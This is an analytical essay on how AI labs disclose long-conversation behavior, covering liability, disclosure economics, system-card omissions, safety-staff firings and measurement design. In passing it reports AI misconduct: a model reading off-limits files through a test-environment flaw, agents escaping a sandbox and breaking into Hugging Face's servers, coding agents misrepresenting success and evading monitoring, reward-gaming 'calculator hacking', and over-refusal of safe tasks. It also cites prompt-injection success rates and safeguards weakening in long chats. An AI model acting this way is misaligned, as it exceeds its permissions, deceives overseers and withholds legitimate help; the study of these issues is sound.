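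Critics disagree about what is wrong with Anthropic's IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that it says a lot about dangers to investors but too little about dangers to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplays the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal business. Both criticisms fit a document that a company writes to sell shares and avoid being sued over them.

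### Did being sued make labs quieter?

Liability doesn't necessarily make labs disclose less. OpenAI published more about long conversations after August 2025, including the October addendum on distressed users, the 2026 posts on safety summaries and on its unreleased model, and the simulated-user tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. Character Technologies responded to the Garcia suit mainly by changing its product. In October 2024, around the time Garcia sued, it announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the service and a clearer reminder that its characters aren't real people.

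Anthropic is not a defendant in any of the user-harm suits described here, which makes it a useful comparison. In September 2026, long after the Raines had quoted OpenAI's 73.5%, Anthropic published a 60% rate for Fable 5.1's handling of self-harm conversations on the API. A plaintiff could quote that figure just as easily. Either Anthropic's lawyers judged the risk acceptable, or the company gave more weight to other reasons to publish.

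Some evidence suggests that the risk of being sued affects which numbers labs publish. OpenAI's post on safety summaries left out the starting rates, the kind of number the Raines had taken from the GPT-5 card. But companies often prefer to advertise improvements whether or not they face lawsuits, and nobody outside OpenAI can see what it decided to leave out. The extra publications don't show that lawsuits cause openness either, because pressure from regulators and the press grew over the same period.

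A rough sum helps explain why a lab might keep publishing but choose its words carefully. If N people suffer harm, each has a chance q of winning a claim, and the average award is L, the expected cost is

N × q × L.

Suppose 100 people would be harmed if the lab stayed silent, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit. The lab could then expect to pay 30 awards. Disclosing the behavior in a figure deep in a system card might protect two people but raise the other 98 people's chance of winning to 40%, because it proves the lab knew about the behavior. The lab could then expect to pay about 39 awards. A clear notice in the app might protect 40 people and lower the other 60 people's chance to 25%, because the lab did warn users, reducing the expected number of awards to 15.

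These numbers are invented, and a notice that users ignore would do much less. Staying silent also carries legal risk, because US plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a case gets past its early stages. A jury may then see the secret test result and hear the plaintiffs suggest that the lab hid it. On these assumptions, liability does more to discourage the technical disclosure that researchers want than the plain warning that Ana needs.

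### Should the law protect labs that disclose?

One possible remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. The broadest version would stop users from suing over any tendency the lab had published. A narrower version would let them sue but prevent them from using the publication itself to prove negligence or a defect.

US law has versions of both ideas. Securities law protects some forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, but Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic can't rely on that protection for its S-1. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to specialist organizations and keeps those analyses out of most lawsuits, though patients can still use their medical records. The hospital analyses stay confidential, however, and a safe harbor for labs would be meant to get information published.

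Under broad immunity for disclosed weaknesses, a lab could list every imaginable weakness in a long document, much as companies do in their risk factors, and leave them unfixed. It would be better protected than a lab that had repaired one serious problem and said nothing. The rule would also take compensation away from people who had no realistic chance of reading the document.

The narrow version could make it harder for plaintiffs to get the underlying test results, even though it still lets them demand those results, because a plaintiff must usually put forward a plausible case first. The Raines found the 73.5% figure in a public card before OpenAI had to hand over anything. If the law had barred them from citing it, they might not have known which records to ask for. A workable rule would have to let plaintiffs cite a disclosure to start a case and restrict its use only at trial.

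Courts would also have to decide what counts as good faith. A lab that publishes a weakness within weeks of finding it has a better claim to protection than one that waits until a family sues. To qualify, a lab could be required to publish by a deadline, give enough detail for someone else to check the result, and notify affected users. It could also lose the protection if it published a danger and then left the product unchanged for months.

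Experience in medicine modestly supports being open about errors even without legal immunity. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors and offering compensation in 2001, and claims and lawsuits against it fell. Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in the state, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. A hospital can identify the patient it harmed and apologize, which a lab with a billion users often can't do.

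Labs have continued to publish under the current rules, so the case for broad immunity is weak. The case for a narrow shield is better, because the current rules protect a repair more than an explanation of why it was needed. California's legislature could correct part of that by extending section 1151 to strict liability claims and to test results that a lab publishes promptly after an injury. That change wouldn't govern the federal suit over the Soelberg deaths, so labs would still have to consider both state and federal evidence rules when writing each disclosure.

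## What commercial and security reasons do labs have to say less?

Labs face little market pressure to publish how their chat assistants behave at turn 40 of a conversation, because customers can't tell a lab that hid a bad result from one that never looked for it. So the well-known economic argument that sellers will disclose without a law, because customers assume the worst about any seller who keeps quiet, mostly fails here. Labs also cite reasons for withholding information, such as competition and the risk of misuse. Those reasons are sound for some kinds of information, but they rarely justify withholding a plain failure rate.

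### Why silence should look suspicious

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Imagine three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that have measured how often their assistants give sound advice at turn 40. Alder's result is 96%, Birch's is 70% and Cedar's is 50%. Customers know the three results but not which lab got which, and will pay more for an assistant they expect to be better. A lab can publish its result or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

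| Labs keeping quiet | What customers expect from a quiet lab | Lab that gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 72% | Alder |
| Birch and Cedar | 60% | Birch |
| Cedar | 50% | None |

At first Birch is better off not publishing, because customers expect its figure to be 72% and it is 70%. Once Alder publishes, customers expect only 60% from Birch, so Birch has to publish too. Cedar can still choose not to publish, but customers now know its result anyway.

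In general, a lab with result q gains by publishing if

q > s,

where s is the average result that customers expect from a lab that says nothing. As long as the quiet labs have different results, the best of them is above the group's average, so it has a reason to leave. Economists call this process unraveling.

### Why it doesn't work for chatbots

In the example, customers know that Cedar has run the test. Suppose instead that each lab has only a chance t of having run it, and that a lab without a result can't prove it has none. A quiet lab may now be hiding 50%, or it may simply not know. Customers should then expect

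s = [(1 − t) × 72 + (t/3) × 50] / [(1 − t) + t/3].

The first term in the numerator stands for labs that never tested, and the second for a lab that tested and got Cedar's result. If t is one half, s is 66.5%, so Cedar gains 16.5 points by withholding its result. Even if customers are 90% sure any given lab has tested, they will expect 55.5% from Cedar.

Customers did not learn that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy until it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update. Before then, they could not tell whether OpenAI had no such test or had run one and buried the result.

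The argument also requires results that customers can compare. Birch could publish the share of sound replies over whole conversations, which might be 97% if most of its mistakes come late. Birch would then look better than Alder, which reports 96% at turn 40. Anthropic and OpenAI already count failures differently, one by conversation and the other by message. A candid lab can even look worse than its rivals. Someone who reads Anthropic's 60% for self-harm conversations, and finds no similar figure for a rival, may conclude that only Claude has the problem.

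And somebody has to read the result. If r is the share of customers who do, and k is what publishing costs the lab in staff time and legal risk, the lab publishes only if

r × (q − s) > k.

If k is five points and every customer reads the results, Alder and Birch still publish. If only one in ten does, Alder gains just 2.4 points by going first, which is less than k, so all three labs stay quiet. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the real share is probably small. Journalists and reviewers raise r when they summarize the cards for customers who don't read them.

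Customers who trust every product further weaken the incentive to disclose. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* models a market where a small fraction of buyers always assume that a product is very safe. Their optimism raises profits on both safer and less safe products and makes voluntary disclosure less attractive. In the model, a firm with a safe product also sometimes prefers to signal its quality indirectly, even when disclosing the evidence would be more efficient. A lab might do this by charging a high price or building a reputation for caution.

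### How much companies publish

If customers penalized companies for disclosing little, the least open companies should be starting to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and how they build them. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant decline. The researchers had changed some of the companies and indicators, so not all of the fall reflects companies becoming more secretive.

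IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. The institute concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. The wide spread of scores supports that conclusion, since unraveling should have pushed them closer together.

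One pattern does fit the theory. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that sell only to other businesses are considerably more transparent than those that also or only serve consumers. A corporate buyer can demand documents and pay someone to read them. But only four companies are in that group, and their lead is largest on "upstream" matters, such as training data and computing power, where they averaged around five times as many points as the rest. Those indicators have little to do with how a model treats a user late in a long conversation.

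The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they are based on, which include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that writes its own report can supply facts that outsiders would miss, so small differences in score between the two groups don't mean much.

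### Would a duty to disclose backfire?

Requiring labs to publish whatever they know could discourage them from investigating risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that firms have more reason to investigate a risk when they can keep unfavorable findings to themselves. They agree that mandatory disclosure would be better for consumers if the amount firms knew were fixed, but firms choose how much to find out.

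Suppose a lab's model gives sound advice at turn 40 in either 90% or 50% of conversations, and the lab thinks the two rates are equally likely. Customers think the same, so they expect 70%. A proper test would cost the lab the equivalent of four percentage points.

If the lab has to publish its results, testing brings it either 90 or 50, an average of 70, and paying 4 for the test leaves it with 66. It keeps 70 if it doesn't test, so it chooses not to.

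If the lab has no duty to publish its test results, it can publish a score of 90% and hide a score of 50%. Suppose the two scores are equally likely and customers still expect 70% from a lab that publishes nothing. Testing is then worth 90 or 70 to the lab, an average of 80, or 76 after costs, compared with 70 for not testing. If customers instead grow suspicious and assume 50% when a lab publishes nothing, testing is worth 66 after costs and not testing is worth 50. The lab runs the test in both cases because it may get a good result to advertise, and its engineers also learn of any bad result.

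Whether society gains or loses overall depends on the case. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary disclosure can be better than mandatory disclosure, including when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect. Buyers who expect full compensation for any harm have no reason to pay less for a riskier product, so firms don't care whether they reveal a risk. Strict liability would do little for Ana, though, because she won't sue anyone over an overpraised budget.

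A duty to disclose probably discourages testing less at labs than at a company that tests only to advertise, because labs need to find faults so they can fix them and train the next model. Labs would still look for faults, but a team that expected every figure to become public might prefer reading and discussing transcripts to calculating a failure rate for each turn.

A duty to test would stop labs from choosing not to know how their models behave over an interaction. In the example, the lab loses its four points and everyone learns whether the answer is 90 or 50. But the test would be hard to write. A lab could satisfy a vague rule by testing ten polite turns, while a precise rule would go out of date or become something that labs train their models to pass. Small developers would also have to pay for the testing. The EU's documentation rules partly impose such a duty for the most advanced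 models, but only the regulator sees what a lab writes about its methods.

### The grounds Anthropic printed

Labs rarely explain what they leave out of a system card. Anthropic did in its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It gave its earlier model Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter, which covers behavior such as lying, cheating on tasks and evading oversight. The model also had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important, then printed the request and the model's answer in the card.

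In the request, Anthropic gave three reasons for omitting information. It didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it couldn't support with reasonable confidence. Otherwise it wanted to be as transparent as it could, and it ruled out saying anything false or importantly misleading.

Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", and the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about selection.

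| What Mythos 5 found missing | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| Details of two observations of resourceful but concerning behavior, which the card covers only in aggregate | Outside partners made them, and describing them requires a third party's approval. Neither is as concerning as the incident the card does describe. |
| One borderline audit result about sensitive content | The result was within the noise. |
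| Some gaps in the audit that staff had identified, such as few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviors | The main discussion was about behaviors too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterize. |

The incident Anthropic did describe was mild. Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, and the partner considered this a borderline case.

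Third-party approval isn't among the three grounds in the request. A partner may have good reasons to withhold approval, especially if the episode exposed a flaw in its own systems. But as labs hand more testing to outsiders, contracts could keep more findings out of the cards, and readers can't judge whether a partner's objection is reasonable.

Noise is a fair reason to leave out a result, provided the lab applies the same rule to flattering results. Anthropic doesn't always use noise as a reason to hide bad news. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on factual accuracy, within the margin of error. The rule is likely to exclude more results from long conversations than from single replies, because long conversations cost more to run, so labs run fewer of them and the margins of error are wider. With a margin as wide as the one in Anthropic's self-harm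 conversations, a real drop of ten points between early and late turns would usually look like noise, and a careful lab could leave it out in good faith.

On the third point, the reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Some behaviors may be too rare to measure, but a lab can still name them. In the same chapter, Anthropic does name another gap that is important here. Its automated audit has "relatively thin coverage" of tasks with very long trajectories.

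The review is a useful experiment that other labs could copy, but it is a limited check. Anthropic asked for a summary fit to publish under the same three constraints, so the summary may omit findings that those constraints ruled out. Anthropic also built the reviewer and chose what to show it. The review covered only the alignment chapter, not the one with the results for self-harm, child safety and elections.

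Competitive sensitivity is the easiest reason to understand but the hardest to check. Training methods, customer data, and test scenarios that took experts months to write are worth protecting because a rival could use them or train on them. A rival would learn almost nothing about building a model from a failure rate at turn 40, but it could put the number in a sales presentation, and a lab may count that as competitive harm too. The public should accept a lab withholding information to keep rivals from using its work, but not to keep them from citing its failure rates to customers.

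### When a warning helps the wrong person

The security argument for saying less is that explaining how a model's safeguards weaken can help someone weaken them deliberately. This argument is strong when the explanation includes working examples, and stronger when the lab has no fix yet. If a lab warns that long chats are less reliable, a person in crisis can start a new one, but someone looking for dangerous instructions can prolong theirs.

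The more detail the warning gives, the more it helps an attacker. OpenAI disclosed in an August 2025 post that safeguards can weaken over long conversations, and anyone can test this by having a long conversation with a model. A transcript showing what worked would help an attacker much more than a failure rate, which adds little to what is already public, so a lab can reasonably publish the rate and withhold the transcript.

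Anthropic already publishes success rates for prompt injection while describing the attacker only in general terms. Its Fable 5.1 card reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts in coding tasks when the model ran without a particular set of safeguards, and in 12.80% with them. If a lab can publish a rate that high for deliberate attacks, it is hard to see why publishing a rate for accidental failures in long chats would be too dangerous.

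The security argument doesn't apply to the many interaction-level tendencies that involve no attacker. Learning that a model praises a user's business plan more warmly after thirty turns, or that a stored memory makes its advice gloomier, doesn't give anyone access to anything dangerous.

Where security does justify saying less, the timing of disclosure matters as well as the amount of detail. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes the findings. This delay is sensible if the fix arrives. If the model keeps failing for months, the delay mostly protects the lab, because attackers can find the weakness themselves and ordinary users have no reason to look for it.

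### What employees feel free to report

Staff first notice some tendencies as a hunch, as when OpenAI's own experts were uneasy about the GPT-4o update. Whether the lab tests a hunch and publishes the result depends partly on whether staff think it is safe to raise it.

OpenAI employees had complained about this before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence. Two months later, Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who was leaving, had complained that the limits on what he could publish were getting stricter.

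The dispute became much more heated in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident OpenAI revealed in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

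OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to Chan (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific violations.

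The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time, and they deny leaking to the press information about a model design that is harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

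Wang's case is about her access to an executive's email inbox. She says the company gave her access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it after she later asked them to. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer often can't publish the details of a dismissal, and a company that couldn't enforce its confidentiality rules would probably let fewer employees see safety results. But if the letter is accurate, at least some of the conduct was ordinary work that the company had known about.

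For disclosure, the true reason for the firings matters less than what the remaining staff believe it was. Employees who can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators might get them fired have good reason to avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help even if the firings were entirely justified, because they would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its employees.

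There is little evidence that staff have gone quiet. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, but the people who wrote it have an obvious stake in the matter. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that many people there were willing to take a public position before the dismissals.

One fear the three expressed in their letter, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, has not come true so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organizations whose staff will work inside the company.

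The critics also worried that outside assessors would get much more limited access, and here they have a better case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both that promise and researchers who think the pilot falls far short of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access isn't what Altman pledged. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report to the public as well as to the company.

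## How can a lab measure a tendency well enough to publish it?

To show that a long conversation changes a model's behavior, a lab has to send the same request after different histories and compare the failure rates. System cards mostly give one score for a set of whole conversations, and that score would drop as conversations got longer even if the model were no more likely to fail on later turns. Comparing histories isn't technically hard, but it requires far more than fifty conversations, a check on the program that grades them, and some evidence that the model acts the same way outside a test.

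### Why a whole-conversation score isn't enough

Suppose a model has the same probability q of failing on every turn, whatever came before. The chance of at least one failure in n turns is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Fable 5.1 failed on 0.7% of single self-harm messages. If that rate stayed constant throughout a conversation, 13% of 20-turn conversations would contain a failure. The actual share on the API was 40%. If we assume those conversations had 20 turns, the model failed on about 2.5% of turns. Even at the favorable end of Anthropic's margin of error, where 26% of conversations contain a failure, the rate per turn is 1.5%, about twice the single-message rate.

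So something probably raised the failure rate, but it may not have been the conversation history. The differences in prompts and grading described earlier could have raised it, and so could the simulated user's escalation. If the user's tactics work as intended, the message at turn 15 is harder than the one at turn 1, and a model given only that message might fail on it too.

Failure rates for each turn would help, but they can mislead. Suppose the model never fails in half of the test scenarios and has a 10% chance of failing on every turn in the other half. On turn 1, 5% of conversations fail. By turn 20, most of the hard conversations have already failed and are no longer counted, so only 1.2% of the remaining ones fail on that turn. The model seems to improve as the conversation goes on, although its behavior never changed. The same effect could conceal real drift.

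*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracks the share of safe replies turn by turn. It started near 100% and fell to roughly 45% by depth 11. To check whether the decline continued, the researchers followed sampled conversations to depth 101 and found that it did. For GPT-OSS-20B on one of the two starting prompts, the share fell from 46% at the end of the shorter experiment to 28%.

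The researchers also graded the simulated user's messages to check whether the latest message alone explained the model's behavior. After depth 30 or 40, around half or more of those messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the model's replies stayed less safe and got worse near the end. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have recovered. This is decent evidence that the conversation history contributes, but the researchers don't claim it is the only cause, and the evidence comes from only two starting prompts.

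### The same request at turns 1, 10 and 50

A cleaner test keeps the request the same and changes what comes before it. A tester could send Ana's budget, with the rent missing, at turn 1, turn 10 and turn 50. In the longer conversations, the earlier turns would be either friendly talk about the bakery or dull exchanges of the same length about something else. The tester would run every version with memory off, then again with memory on and a few notes about Ana stored.

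Here are invented results, showing how often the model approves the budget without noticing that the rent is missing.

| What comes before the budget | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (turn 1) | 5% | 11% |
| 9 neutral turns | 6% | 12% |
| 9 friendly turns | 12% | 20% |
| 49 neutral turns | 8% | 15% |
| 49 friendly turns | 22% | 41% |

With memory off, 49 neutral turns add 3 points, which is the effect of length. Making those turns friendly adds another 14. The stored notes add 6 points in a fresh chat but 19 after a long friendly one, so the combination costs more than its parts:

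(41 − 22) − (11 − 5) = 13 points.

A lab that tested long chats only with memory off, and memory only in new chats, would miss those 13 points, even though regular users are likely to have long chats with memory on.

Switching memory on can also add instructions to the system prompt, as it did in the experiment with students' chat histories. Running the test again with memory on but nothing stored would show whether the notes or the instructions changed the answer.

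The tester also has to decide who writes the earlier replies. If every model gets the same transcript, most will be continuing from replies they didn't write, which can change their scores. A better method is to send each model the same user messages, let it write its own replies, and save the transcripts for reuse. If a difference appears, the tester can change one saved reply at a time, as Li and colleagues did, to find the turn that caused it.

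*DailySafe* (2026) shows that matched histories work with current models. The researchers edited one earlier user message in each of 60 everyday safety cases with images, leaving the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies unchanged. In one case, a garage has 2.10 meters of clearance, and the user says the vehicle is 2.26 meters tall in one version and 2.00 meters tall in the other. Four models answered both versions of each case three times, giving 180 trials per model and version.

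| Model | Went ahead when there was a risk | Went ahead when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |

Because only one message changed, the researchers can attribute the difference to that message. Without the second column, Opus 5.5 would have looked best by a wide margin, but that column shows it also failed to go ahead in more than a quarter of the trials where the vehicle or other item fitted.

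In these cases the history should change the answer. To test for sycophancy or priming, a tester would instead change a detail that should make no difference, such as whether Ana had thanked the model warmly, and a good model would judge the budget the same way both times.

### How many conversations it takes

For a rate p measured on n independent conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is m = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

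n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| Margin around a rate of 60% | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| ± 14 points | 47 |
| ± 10 points | 92 |
| ± 5 points | 369 |
| ± 3 points | 1,024 |

Anthropic's margin of error for Fable 5.1 was 14 points, which implies about 47 test conversations if it is a 95% interval. But neither the tables with the self-harm results nor the surrounding text gives a confidence level. Some researchers report one standard error instead, and in that case the test would have had just 12 conversations. A 95% interval is the more natural reading, because Anthropic used that label for its error bars when it published self-harm results for older models, but stating the confidence level in the caption would remove the doubt.

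In those older results, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. Anthropic updates its tests routinely, so changes in the tests may explain some or all of the drop to Fable 5.1's 60%. To show a trend, a lab has to keep part of its test set unchanged and run old and new models on it together.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, and they often aren't. Anthropic's 160 influence-operations conversations, for example, come from only 16 scenarios. If a model mishandles one conversation about fake supporters, it will probably mishandle the next. With k conversations per scenario and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number is

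n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.2, the 160 conversations carry as much information as 57 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 60% rate grows from about 8 percentage points to 13. Writing more scenarios would narrow that margin more than running each scenario more often.

A perfect score needs a margin of error too. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 100% on child safety conversations on claude.ai, but gave no margin. When a test finds no failures in n conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n. The margin for the API version of the test suggests that it used roughly 140 conversations. If the claude.ai version used as many, a 2% failure rate would be compatible with the perfect score.

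Comparing two turns takes more data than measuring one, especially when the difference is small. The invented lab from the legal discussion had 98% good first replies and 80% at turn 40. With fifty conversations at each point, it would find a gap of 18 points, give or take about 12, which is enough to detect the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point effect of length in Ana's table, a rise from 5% to 8%, a lab would need about 1,050 conversations in each condition.

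The lab can reduce the cost by saving the conversation histories and generating only the last reply, instead of writing a thousand new 50-turn conversations each time. It would still need many different histories, because a hundred replies to one transcript mostly show the effect of that transcript.

### A small design that worked

A careful comparison sometimes needs very little data. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, ICML 2026) used only 27 conversations to test whether a model would endorse a user's unfounded beliefs less often if something regularly brought it back to the facts.

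The researchers created nine simulated users and put each through three 12-turn conversations. In one, the assistant got periodic "grounding" prompts; in another, it got a single instruction to adopt a safety-minded persona; and in the third, there was no intervention. The researchers then removed the system messages, the intervention prompts and the assistant's reasoning, and had two models from the GPT-5 series score how far the assistant had confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

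Every simulated user appeared in all three conditions, so the researchers could compare each user's scores across conditions. Scores were 0.55 points lower with grounding than without any intervention, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.73. The significance test assumes that grounding has no effect, so each user's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Nine differences have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs. The reported p-value, 0.0078, corresponds to 4 of those 512, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

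The pilot found no difference between periodic grounding and the single persona instruction. Nine users are too few to show that the two methods work equally well, but the result is a reason not to claim yet that periodic grounding is the better remedy.

The researchers also checked whether the judges could have guessed which condition they were grading. A simple program that read the cleaned text identified the condition in 15 of 27 conversations (55.6%), when random guessing would average nine. The interventions left traces in the assistant's style, and the judges might have reacted to those. Few studies of long conversations run this check, though it takes almost no effort.

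The pilot doesn't measure drift, because it scores each conversation as a whole and doesn't compare responses to the same request made early and late. A lab could keep the design but, instead of varying the policy three ways, place the request at three different points in the conversation. Nine invented users would be enough to detect a large effect on a graded scale, but not to estimate a rate that Ana could rely on.

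### Invented users and real ones

Simulated users let a lab create matched histories and repeat a conversation about suicide a thousand times without putting anybody at risk. But a simulated user follows instructions, while a real person in distress may ramble, stop for an hour, or change the subject. A lab should repeat part of its test with a different model as the user, and check whether reviewers can tell real messages from simulated ones when shown a mixture of both.

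Real conversations avoid that problem. Anthropic has used some to test whether Claude can correct course after a conversation has already taken a worrying turn. OpenAI has gone further, with a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call deployment simulation:

1. They sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
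2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. An unreleased model writes the next reply.
4. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, which gives a forecast for each.
5. After release, the same graders check real traffic, so the researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened.

One study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The study's method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older sets of deliberately hard prompts did so in 7.

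Forecasts of the rates themselves were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a behavior in which a model games its training rewards. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the real product, which engineers could reduce. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. A lab can use a forecast this accurate to tell whether a problem affects one user in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, but not to establish a rise from 5% to 8%.

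Privacy also limits what the sample covers. The sample leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Someone with an embarrassing question might well choose a Temporary Chat. The maker of Ana's planning app uses the API, so the sample wouldn't include its customers either.

Deployment simulation grades only one new reply, so it doesn't show how a conversation would have developed with the new model. That matters less for measuring drift, since the real history is already there. Sorting the results by turn number wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because long conversations also differ from short ones in topic and in the kind of person who has them. A lab could instead copy a real conversation at turn 50, add a standard request to the copy, and compare the answer with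 one from a fresh chat. Ding and colleagues did this with coding sessions. The request has to fit the conversation, so a lab couldn't use a request for a bakery budget in a conversation about divorce.

Monitoring after release shows how a model behaves with actual users, and it is the only source with enough data on very rare events. However, it is weak evidence about causes. If people who stay for fifty turns get more flattery, the long chat may have made the model flatter them, or people who enjoy flattery may stay longer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each. For an interaction-level tendency, it makes sense to use real traffic to choose which histories to test, and matched histories to find out whether those histories change the model's behavior.

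Outside researchers have no stake in a flattering result, but they usually have no access to real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that privacy generally prevents labs from sharing them, so the most informative data stays with the companies whose models are being examined. Public collections of chats are a partial substitute. When Williams and colleagues started from one of these, WildChat, the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

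*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the outside research group. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, only 0.063% produced serious flags for Astra. Each of the paper's rates is about thirty times OpenAI's, but the models, users and definitions of a serious case also differed, and a rate published without its definition is close to useless for comparing companies.

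### When the grader is wrong

Nobody reads a million conversations, so labs rely on models to grade them. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The lab will then observe

s × r + f × (1 − r).

When a behavior is rare, false positives make up most of the observed rate. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, and the grader catches 90% of bad replies but also flags 1% of good ones, the observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The same grader would distort the rate of a common behavior only slightly.

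Some of this overcounting is deliberate. Anthropic grades its single-message harm tests conservatively to see as many kinds of failure as possible. For example, it flags a reply about drugs that gives procedural details even if the reply discourages drug use. That makes sense for a team looking for things to fix, but a reader may mistake the published rate for the rate of dangerous answers.

Grading errors that vary with conversation length are worse for a study of drift, because they can create apparent drift where there is none. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% at every turn and the grader catches 90% of failures. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good replies in a fresh chat but 4% after fifty turns, because it has more text to misread, the observed failure rate rises from 5.5% to 8.3%. The lab would then report drift even though the model's failure rate never changed.

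Human reviewers can measure s and f on a random sample of replies, including ones the grader passed. They need to measure each separately for early and late turns. For some behaviors, the grader doesn't need the history. The budget and the reply are enough to check whether Ana's rent is missing from the assessment, so the tester can hide the turn number from the grader.

A grader may also favor its own style. In DailySafe, Claude Opus 5.5 classified the replies of all four models, including its own. That wouldn't be a reason to discard the result if a second grader from another company agreed. A lab that grades its own models could also use an outside grader to check its results.

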